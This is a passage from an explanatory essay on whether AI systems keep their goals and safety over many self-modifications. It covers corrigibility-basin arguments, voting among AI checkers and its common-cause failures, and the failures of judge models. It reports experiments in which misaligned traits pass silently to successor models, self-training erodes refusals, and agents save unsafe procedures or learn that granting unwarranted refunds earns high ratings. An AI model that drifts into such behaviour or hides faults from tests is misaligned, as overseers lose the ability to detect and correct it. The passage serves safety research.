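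The critics also disagreed about the shape of the basin. For a basin to exist, the pull must work in every direction in which a mind can vary. A sceptic reasoned that with a million directions, this requires a million separate claims to be true at once, which is unlikely. This is the billion-step argument with directions in place of steps. A reply argued that stability in one direction is not independent of stability in another, and that the changes an AI actually makes probably lie along relatively few directions, since most possible changes would make it work worse. Christiano granted that some small changes would push a mind out of the basin, and he saw the task as finding designs whose likely successors all stay inside it.

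### Faults that appear only after the tests

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that the basin describes ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail, understand why and try again. He expects this process to fix every detectable fault quickly and then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the main problems.

Gillen compares the developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and high drag, but not whether rusted bolts will hold in a storm, so the builder has to estimate how hard waves can strike and make each part strong enough. For an AI, the storm corresponds to the time when it has helped to run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought deeply about why it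 does what it does. The AI might have habits that keep its behaviour acceptable but that it would drop after examining them, or a desire that it has never considered because it could not fulfil it, and early tests would reveal neither.

With current training methods, the easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the AI on examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but the developers do not know whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. If the AI has only learned to pass the test, they have lost their evidence of the fault. In the lock-in model, this would turn a repairable error into one that the corrector cannot see.

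A commenter asked Gillen why an AI could not begin to run into a problem and report it while it still wanted to. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought most cases would be more abrupt, because people usually realise all at once that they do not endorse a habit. Other commenters pointed out that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it and tend to lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen thought the religious comparison was decent, but said each stage may itself be a slow build-up followed by a sudden change of mind.

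This disagreement is about how long an error can still be corrected. Suppose the overseers have a 5 per cent chance of catching a problem at each step. They have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it in time if the AI goes on reporting honestly for 100 steps after the problem starts, but only a 5 per cent chance if it does so for one step. Analogies with human habits and beliefs cannot settle which case is closer to the truth because, as Gillen pointed out, an AI that can redesign itself has ways of changing that people lack.

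Gillen considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining faults that would pass every available test and judging how likely each one was. He acknowledges that this exercise can overstate the danger, because it encourages people to invent implausible flaws, or understate it, because people find it hard to imagine mechanisms they did not intend. He agrees with defenders of the approach that every fault the developers catch improves the odds, but disagrees about how soon the improvement levels off. In the good outcome he can foresee, engineers recognise that they are poor at finding and fixing such faults, and stop until they have systems whose beliefs and desires they can read.

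### Voting among copies

Several correctors can also check one another. Suppose each copy of a checker gives the wrong verdict on 1 per cent of changes, and the majority decides. If the copies err independently, three of them reach a wrong verdict with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 × 10^-4. Fifteen copies reach a wrong verdict only if at least eight err on the same change, which has a probability of about 6 × 10^-13.

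This changes if several copies make the same error for the same reason (a common-cause error), because comparing them does not reveal it. The right-hand columns of the table add a probability of 10^-4 that all the copies share such an error.

| Copies | Failure per step if errors are independent | Steps at 1% total risk | Failure per step with a common cause of 10^-4 | Steps at 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
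| 1 | 10^-2 | 1 | 10^-2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 34 | 4.0 × 10^-4 | 25 |
| 5 | 9.9 × 10^-6 | 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 91 |
| 15 | 6 × 10^-13 | 17 billion | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 100 |

Fifteen mediocre checkers are enough to keep the system safe for a billion steps if their errors are independent. When the checkers share a common cause of error, no number of copies can keep it safe for more than about a hundred steps, and copies after the fifth add almost nothing. Identical copies of one AI are especially likely to share errors, and even the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested failed together more often than independent errors would explain.

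The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such voting in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He allowed for the possibility that the device that counts the votes also fails. Let η be the chance that each of three inputs is wrong, and ε the chance that the counting device reverses the result. If all these errors are independent, the chance that the output is wrong is

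η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When the outputs of each round of voting feed into the next, the error settles at a steady level if ε is below 1/6 and the signal starts out accurate enough. For an ε of 1 per cent, that level is about 1.03 per cent, however many rounds follow. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rises towards one half and the output ends up no better than a coin toss. A long computation can therefore stay accurate even with unreliable parts, provided their error rate is low enough.

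The error can never fall below ε, because nothing checks the last device. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a large bundle of wires instead of one, and to take the value that most of the wires carry. Large enough bundles make the machine as reliable as its designer wants, but they require a great many extra parts. His theory requires errors to be independent and every signal to have a correct value that all the undamaged parts agree on.

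### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this for AIs whose decisions have no single correct answer. He had earlier suggested capability amplification, which combines many weak agents into a slower but more capable one. Developers would train a fast agent to imitate the combination, then repeat the process. But if ten agents each have a 1 per cent chance of behaving badly, and one bad agent is enough to spoil the result, the combination goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Over several rounds, even an extremely small chance of failure could approach 1. Christiano wrote that these cascading failures might well make the plan fail if nothing reduced them.

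Reliability amplification is meant to reduce alignment errors. Let ε be the chance that an agent is malicious. The procedure draws three agents at random, lets them talk and asks each to propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure chooses at random among those with the most votes. The chance that two or more of the three are malicious is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The chance that exactly one is malicious is larger, about 3ε. A random choice among the three proposals would then pick the bad one a third of the time, so the total risk would be ε, the same as with a single agent. The procedure therefore helps only if the two good agents recognise each other, or recognise good proposals, more often than chance.

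If good agents always recognise each other, the vote reduces the risk from ε to about 3ε². Whether this offsets the added risk from capability amplification depends on the initial value of ε. If ε starts at 0.1 per cent, a tenfold increase from amplification raises it to 1 per cent and the vote reduces it to 0.03 per cent, so each full cycle makes the agent more reliable. If ε starts at 1 per cent, the same increase raises it to about 10 per cent and the vote reduces it only to about 3 per cent, so each cycle makes the agent less reliable. With a tenfold increase, the cycle improves reliability only when ε starts below about 1 in 300. Christiano thought that good agents would generally recognise each other imperfectly, and that the vote would then divide the risk by some constant factor instead of squaring it.

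Voting also makes the agent less capable, because its members spend time arguing with one another instead of thinking about the task. Suppose that a round of capability amplification adds 5 units of ability and multiplies the risk by 10, while a round of reliability amplification removes 3 units and divides the risk by 100. Two rounds of capability amplification and one of reliability amplification would then add 7 units and leave the risk unchanged. If the reliability round removed 12 units instead, the same combination would lose 2. Christiano considered a net gain in ability without added risk quite plausible but not certain.

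He described several ways the scheme could fail. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents with different good answers cannot agree, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and the risk stays at 1 per cent. Long projects have a similar problem because the first action may make sense only as part of one agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others cannot continue unless all three agreed on a plan beforehand. The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose, even though they are the majority. This seriously limits the scheme's use in self-modification, where the newest version is supposed to be more capable than the versions that check it.

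One reader objected that three identical agents cannot usefully outvote one another. Christiano's scheme covers only failures that affect a whole agent at random. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of copies of Christiano, each with an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million. Among forty copies, the chance that two or more have the urge on the same day is less than one in a billion, so the others could nearly always restrain the one that did.

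Some situations, however, might affect every copy in the same way. An argument that persuades one copy to do harm would probably persuade all forty. Christiano treated making such situations rarer or harder to find as a separate problem, called security amplification. If one step in 10,000 presents such a situation, the failure rate is at least 10^-4 per step, no matter how many copies vote.

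## Biological and computing systems that survive very many steps

Cells, redundant computer programs and teams of language-model agents all repeat error-prone steps many times. Researchers have measured how often those steps fail and how much correction helps. Some of the measurements also test whether errors are independent, as the case for voting assumes. These results do not carry over directly to an AI's goals, because each correction method needs a reference, such as an old strand of DNA or the known solution to a puzzle, and a goal may have no equivalent.

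### DNA copying

Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA, which consists of two paired strands of chemical letters (nucleotides). There are four kinds of letter, and each kind pairs with a fixed partner on the other strand. The cell separates the strands, and enzymes called polymerases build a new matching strand for each. A human cell has about 6.4 billion pairs of letters, so copying them places about 12.8 billion new letters. If each letter counts as a step, a single cell division takes more than twelve times as many steps as Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

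In base selection, the polymerase picks the letter that fits the old strand. In proofreading, it removes a letter it has just added if the pair doesn't match. In mismatch repair, other enzymes find wrong pairs in the finished DNA and replace the new letter. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* gives rounded figures for how much each process contributes in a human cell.

| After | Wrong letters per letter copied | Wrong letters per cell division |
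|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 10^-5 | about 128,000 |
| Proofreading | 10^-7 | about 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 10^-10 | about 1, shared between two daughter cells |

*Fidelity of DNA replication* puts the improvement in accuracy from proofreading between tenfold and a thousandfold. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* reports a direct measurement for mismatch repair. When researchers deleted a gene involved in mismatch repair from yeast whose polymerase could not proofread, the mutation rate rose 157-fold on average, so the repair had been removing more than 99 per cent of the errors that reached it.

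Proofreading and mismatch repair work well together partly because, unlike identical checkers that vote, they have different weaknesses. Proofreading is worse at catching errors in which one letter replaces another of similar structure, but mismatch repair is especially good at catching those, so these errors end up as rare as those in which the two letters differ in structure.

Proofreading and mismatch repair both use the old strand as their reference. A mismatched pair shows that one of two letters is wrong but not which, so the cell treats the old letter as correct. If a wrong letter survives until the next round of copying, it becomes part of an old strand, and the cell gives it a matching partner. Neither process can then detect the error. In the drift model's terms, each version compares its successor with itself, not with the original. At about one error per division, a line of human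 cells would accumulate roughly a thousand changes in a thousand divisions.

### The error threshold

Genomes have kept working for billions of years because natural selection removes many of the bad copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to succeed.

Suppose that a message has L letters and that each has a probability u of being wrong in a copy. A whole copy is correct with probability (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−Lu), which is the survival formula with letters in place of steps. Suppose also that carriers of the original message leave σ times as many copies as carriers of altered ones. In each generation, the original gains by a factor of σ from this advantage and loses by a factor of e^(−Lu) through copying errors. If one ignores the rare mutations that restore it, the original lasts only if

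σe^(−Lu) > 1, or L < (ln σ)/u.

Natural selection can preserve a message with up to 0.69 errors per copy if its carriers reproduce twice as fast as the others, and up to 2.3 if they reproduce ten times as fast, so the limit is roughly one error per copy. Above that limit, the original message disappears even though its carriers reproduce fastest. With base selection alone, at 10^-5 errors per letter, natural selection could preserve a message of about 100,000 letters. At 10^-10, it could preserve one of about 10 billion.

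The number of generations does not appear in this condition. A population that copies accurately enough can keep its message indefinitely, although any single line of descent soon loses it. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports that DNA-based microorganisms make about 0.003 to 0.004 mutations each time they copy a genome, far below the limit of one. This rate per genome is nearly constant across species, so longer genomes need more accurate copying. At 0.0035 mutations per copy, a genome of 50,000 letters has an error rate of 7 × 10^-8 per letter, and one of 5 million letters has a rate of 7 × 10^-10. At the same rate per genome, a single line of descent would have an even chance of carrying a mutation after about 200 generations and a 3 per cent chance of having none after 1,000. The population keeps the original because other lines still have it and outbreed the damaged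 ones.

An AI that replaces itself with one successor has no such population. If the successor has lost the goal, no intact copies compete with it, unless someone has kept the earlier version and can tell that the new one is worse.

Even with a population, selection preserves whatever reproduces, which may not be the original message. A bacterium with a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic displaces its unaltered relatives wherever the drug is present. Every cell alive today comes from an unbroken line of cell divisions more than three billion years long, which is over three billion steps even at one division a year. The descendants of those early cells include oak trees and mushrooms, but some genes have changed little in that time because organisms with damaged versions died or left fewer offspring. By analogy, if developers or users keep the AI systems that perform best, they will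 preserve an AI's original goal only to the extent that losing it makes the AI perform worse.

As copying becomes more accurate, correcting each remaining error takes more energy. Two microorganisms that live in hot environments have error rates five times lower than the usual total implies, which suggests that evolution balances the need for accuracy against the energy it requires. The accuracy of DNA copying therefore doesn't show how accurate a copying system could be.

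### Programs that fail together

Redundant software is closer to the case of AI checkers that vote. In N-version programming, different people write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

For an experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote the control program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The reference was a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference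 program's.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together on 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. If failures were independent, the chance of that happening even once would have been less than one in a trillion.

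Voting still helped, but much less than the theory of independent errors predicts. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions voting together. If their errors had been independent, the three would have failed on about one input in a million. If the total risk of failure is limited to 1 per cent, a system with the observed rate can take 250 steps, while one with independent errors could take about 9,000.

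About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees but not both. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They later found that even unrelated faults, in different parts of the programs, could cause failures on the same inputs.

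Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led project had used a process closely related to the critics' own and had also found that failures were not independent. In the critics' experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, including one identical pair. Later testing revealed five more faults, including another identical pair. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing catches individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

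Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 language models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more of these 48 programs to fail together. If the programs' errors were independent, about 115 such inputs would be expected.

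| Experiment | Versions | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three that vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 7 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-5 | about 18-fold |
| NASA-led project | 20 | 6 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-4 | 30-fold |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 3-fold |

The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs but gained less from voting, mostly because of one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far too large. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs both failed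 on exactly the same inputs.

A vote protects well against one unusually bad program. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. The vote fails when two of the three programs make the same mistake. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to the specification's ambiguous description of angles. When a specification is ambiguous, the vote follows whichever reading most of the programs implement, whether or not that reading was intended.

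The researchers could count these shared errors because they had a trusted program for comparison. Knight and Leveson report that researchers in two earlier studies took an output as correct when both versions agreed, so they might have missed a common error. Developers who ask several AIs whether a successor has kept its goals could likewise miss a shared error if they have no independent way to check.

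### Shared mistakes among language models

The launch program is a single task, but language models also share errors on much broader material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The comparison used only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree whenever both are right.

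On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent agreement. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice. Some agreement is likely even between unrelated models, because more of them will choose a plausible wrong answer than an absurd one. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters in a vote, because each model that shares a wrong answer adds a vote for it.

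Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the panel to detect.

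Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong. Both errors would matter if an older AI had to approve a more capable successor, since it might reject a sound change it did not understand and approve a bad one based on a mistake it would also make.

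### A million steps without an error

Despite these shared errors, language models have completed a very long task by voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Language models working alone had failed after a few hundred moves at most.

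Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model made an error about once in 1,000 moves, so a run without correction would almost certainly fail before reaching a million moves.

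To correct errors, the system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer had three more votes than any other. If e is the chance of a wrong answer and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the wrong answer wins with probability

e³/(e³ + (1 − e)³).

When e is 0.001, the risk of an error is about 10^-9 per move, or about 0.1 per cent over the whole puzzle. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

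The system needed at least three answers for every move, more than three million in total. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of answers needed for a task of s steps grows roughly in proportion to s ln s. By the same formula, a lead of four instead of three would keep the risk over a billion moves at about 0.1 per cent. If the errors were independent, reaching the reliability that Yudkowsky argues is necessary would take few extra answers per step.

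The errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs of the model never erred on the same position, but each run probably contained only about ten errors, so the trial could rule out only a heavy overlap. In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such cases at most, but they found many more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer, which often came from confused reasoning, removed some of these joint errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

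Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model had a 60 per cent chance of making the same wrong move in some position, that move would win the vote 77 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead would make the wrong result even more likely. One such position among the million would probably have ruined the run.

### Models that see their own errors

Each call in the puzzle included a record of only the last move. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model does a long task with its earlier answers in view. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

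Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate of 1 per cent would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 69.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with their own, some deliberately wrong. The more errors this history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even though the researchers judged each turn only by whether it updated the previous total correctly. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did.

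This effect mainly influences whether failures can be reversed, not how likely a first failure is, because a model that has made no errors has none to imitate. After one mistake, it becomes more likely to make another, so an error it might have corrected can lead to a series of errors.

The effect did not appear in models trained to reason at length before answering, which did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the record omitted their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models without such training, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. In a separate test, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which is about one error in 10,000 additions if its error rate was constant. Taking a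 majority vote among several complete answers to such a task helped only marginally, whereas the Hanoi system voted on each move before going on to the next.

Clearing the history works for these tasks because the current total, or the position of the disks, contains everything needed for the next step. The model also stays the same throughout. But if an AI has rewritten its goal, deleting the record of the change leaves the new goal in place.

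### When nobody has the right answer in advance

Every step of the puzzle and the additions has one correct answer, which the researchers knew beforehand. They could therefore measure the error rate on a sample of steps, calculate how many votes the whole task would need, and confirm afterwards that the result was right. The voting system did not have the answers, but it could count votes by checking whether two replies were identical.

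Two designs for a new AI would almost never be identical, even if both preserved the goal perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two different answers mean the same thing. Splitting a large change into small pieces also makes agreement easier, and they calculate that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece. But it is unclear how to divide goal preservation this way, since changes can interact. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with agents that propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals, but they tested these agents on multiplying large numbers, which again has a known answer.

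Suppose 15 copies of the heating system vote on whether the new thermometer software preserves the system's goal. If every copy uses the new software, each one compares a reading of 20 in Fahrenheit with an instruction of 20 in Celsius, finds that the numbers match, and approves the change, even though the building is at minus 7 Celsius. A separate Celsius thermometer would help more than any number of extra copies.

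Developers can supply such a reference for parts of a goal. For example, they can decide in advance that an AI must stop when an authorised person tells it to, and test every successor on many versions of that situation. Voting and repeated testing can then make errors in judging those tests very rare. That error rate applies only to situations for which the developers specified the right behaviour, and a successor could still differ from its predecessor in others.

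## Experiments in which AI models change themselves or train successors

The model did not change during the puzzle and addition experiments. In other experiments, which are closer to self-modification, one version's output shapes the next version.

### Models trained on their own output

The early experiments studied how the quality of a model's output changes over generations, rather than how its goals change. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse when Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained each generation of a model on material that the previous generation had produced. Rare kinds of content disappeared and later generations grew worse, an effect known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the error kept growing if each generation's output replaced the earlier data. If the researchers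 kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the error stayed below a fixed limit, however many generations followed.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates the average of some quantity from 10,000 samples, and that its estimate is typically 0.01 off. It then produces 10,000 new samples centred on its own estimate. If the next generation uses only these, errors build up as they do without a corrector, to about 0.01 × √N after N generations. If the data accumulate instead, generation k has k batches to learn from. The newest batch counts for only 1/k of the estimate and adds an error of only 0.01/k. The average squared error is then

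0.01² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 0.01² × π²/6,

so the typical error never exceeds 0.013. Keeping a fixed share of original data in every generation also works, for the same reason as a corrector that removes part of the deviation at every step. The last column of the table shows what happens if each generation's output also leans by 0.001 in the same direction.

| Training data for each generation | Typical random error after a million generations | Error from the constant bias |
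|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 1,000 |
| All data so far | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10% original data, 90% latest output | 0.024 | 0.009 |

With accumulated data, the error from the bias keeps growing, but so slowly that it is only 0.02 after a billion generations. In both lower rows, the older data act as a reference that new errors cannot easily outweigh.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* and conclude that the outcome depends partly on whether real data remain available. They also warn that model collapse is not necessarily a safety failure. Retained data can preserve only what they record. For example, a large collection of human writing keeps a model's text varied and natural, but it may contain little trace of a goal that developers added in later training.

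### A trait that passes through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce only sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on what was left. The student became fond of owls too, and misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. This happened only when the two models came from the same base model.

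The shared origin matters because of how training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Let the base model have weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the fondness for owls. The student starts at θ. On any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and δ is a positive multiple of

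δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, including the weights that have to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It covers a single small step and does not determine how much of the trait will pass.

An AI that trains a successor on its own output may well start from the same base model it was built on, so removing suspicious examples from the training data might not keep a bad goal out of the successor. The same mechanism could equally help an intact goal survive. The experiment shows that a successor can inherit an error, but not that errors grow from one successor to the next. Gong and colleagues add that similar faults in several successors do not prove inheritance, because the faults may have some other common cause.

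### Small shifts that feed on themselves

In self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, so they share an origin. The teacher receives extra text along with the prompt, such as a comment on an answer, and the student learns to respond the same way without it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this process, using each updated model as the next teacher.

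The experiment used two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and trained them on 20 harmful requests that both had at first refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither phrase made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. The table shows the share of 440 other unsafe requests that the models complied with in the variant where the student learns from the teacher's written answers.

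| Training | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests, with "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Harmful requests, with a simulated user who accepts refusals | up to 64% | not tested |
| Specially selected harmless requests, with "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

Compliance rose over successive rounds while performance in mathematics and instruction following stayed intact, so a developer who tested only the model's abilities would have missed the change. The effect was more severe in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A control phrase, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

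The process has no fixed reference because each update changes the teacher as well as the student. A small shift in one round can therefore carry over into the next, whereas a student with an unchanging teacher can at most learn to match it. Keeping the original data, by contrast, preserves a fixed reference.

The percentages overstate the danger in some respects. For each model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the pass through the training prompts that gave the worst combined score on two tests, so the figures describe the model at its worst point in training rather than at the end. The harmless requests that caused the effect came from a search that used an already misaligned model to find the most damaging updates. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause it. Ordinary data may therefore carry a much lower risk, although mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones did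 not prevent the decline.

The second test, which rates how harmful the answers are, gave a milder result. After training on the selected harmless requests, Qwen3 complied with 83 per cent of the requests in the first test but scored 24 per cent in the second. Qwen3 14B, one of the two models under study, judged the answers in the second test, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges tend to miss errors they would make themselves.

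### Refusals lost during ordinary self-training

Models also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they train only to improve at ordinary tasks. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested three models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters and two methods of self-training. In one, the model practises mathematics on problems it has generated. In the other, Absolute Zero, it sets its own tasks and solves them. Each run lasted 500 training steps.

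At the start, the models refused 96 to 99 per cent of 520 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then declined more slowly to around 70 to 75 per cent.

If refusals fell from 97.5 to 80 per cent in 200 steps at a constant rate, each step removed roughly 0.1 per cent of the remaining refusals. At that rate, the models would have refused only 59 per cent of the requests by step 500. They still refused more than 70 per cent, so the loss per step must have fallen. Something may have been pulling the models back, or they may simply have been changing less by then because they had learned most of what the exercises could teach them. In that case, a new kind of exercise could start the decline again.

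Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had found a similar decline over a shorter run. They used Absolute Zero to train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, even though the exercises the models generated for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. They call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and harmful results.

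### Changes to memory and working methods

An agent can change its behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent that worked on a set of programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. They also studied AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise a model's work, over 20 rounds. The table compares these results with the self-training runs. The loss per round in the table is the constant proportional loss that would produce the same total change.

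| What changed | Model | Rounds | Refusals before | Refusals after | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Liu and colleagues) | Three models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | 500 | 96–99% | 70–75% | 0.06% |
| Memory (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 3 | 99.4% | 54.4% | 18% |
| Workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 20 | 36.3% | 5.6% | 9% |

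The drop in refusals per round varies about 300-fold, but this is weak evidence of which kind of change is more dangerous, because the rounds and the refusal tests differed. A round of self-training is one small adjustment to the weights, while a round of the memory experiment covers a whole set of programming problems. For memory and workflow, Shao and colleagues measured refusals only at the beginning and the end, so their figures cannot show whether the decline was steady, was sudden or had stopped before the end.

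The workflow result is surprising because the final workflow looks harmless. It asks the model for three answers and selects one. The selection step tended to select more detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the more detailed answer could also be more dangerous. In one case it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. Having several copies answer the same question made the system less safe here because the selection rule didn't account for safety.

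In another experiment, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B stored its experiences over 100 simulated interactions. Its behaviour seemed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and so learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This looks more like the sudden failure in the billion-step argument than gradual drift. But each test used only ten queries, so a single answer changed the result by ten percentage points, and a slow decline beforehand could have gone unnoticed.

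Shao and colleagues also gave agents pairs of similar tasks in which they could write a tool for the first and reuse it in the second. Averaged across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether the problem would grow over many.

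Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether a harmful procedure persists after the malicious request that produced it is gone. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard script. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent supplies this one. In each of 25 series, an agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and updated its library of saved procedures after every three tasks. It then received three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the library carried over.

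All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Mao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating the library. Every combination saved unsafe procedures, and 15 combinations went on to cause harm in the new session. Updating also made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would often have kept the changes. The result shows that an agent may repeat an error long after the instruction that caused it, with no sign of that instruction remaining. It does not show that agents drift this way on their own, because the researchers supplied the malicious tasks.

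### Attempts to prevent or undo the changes

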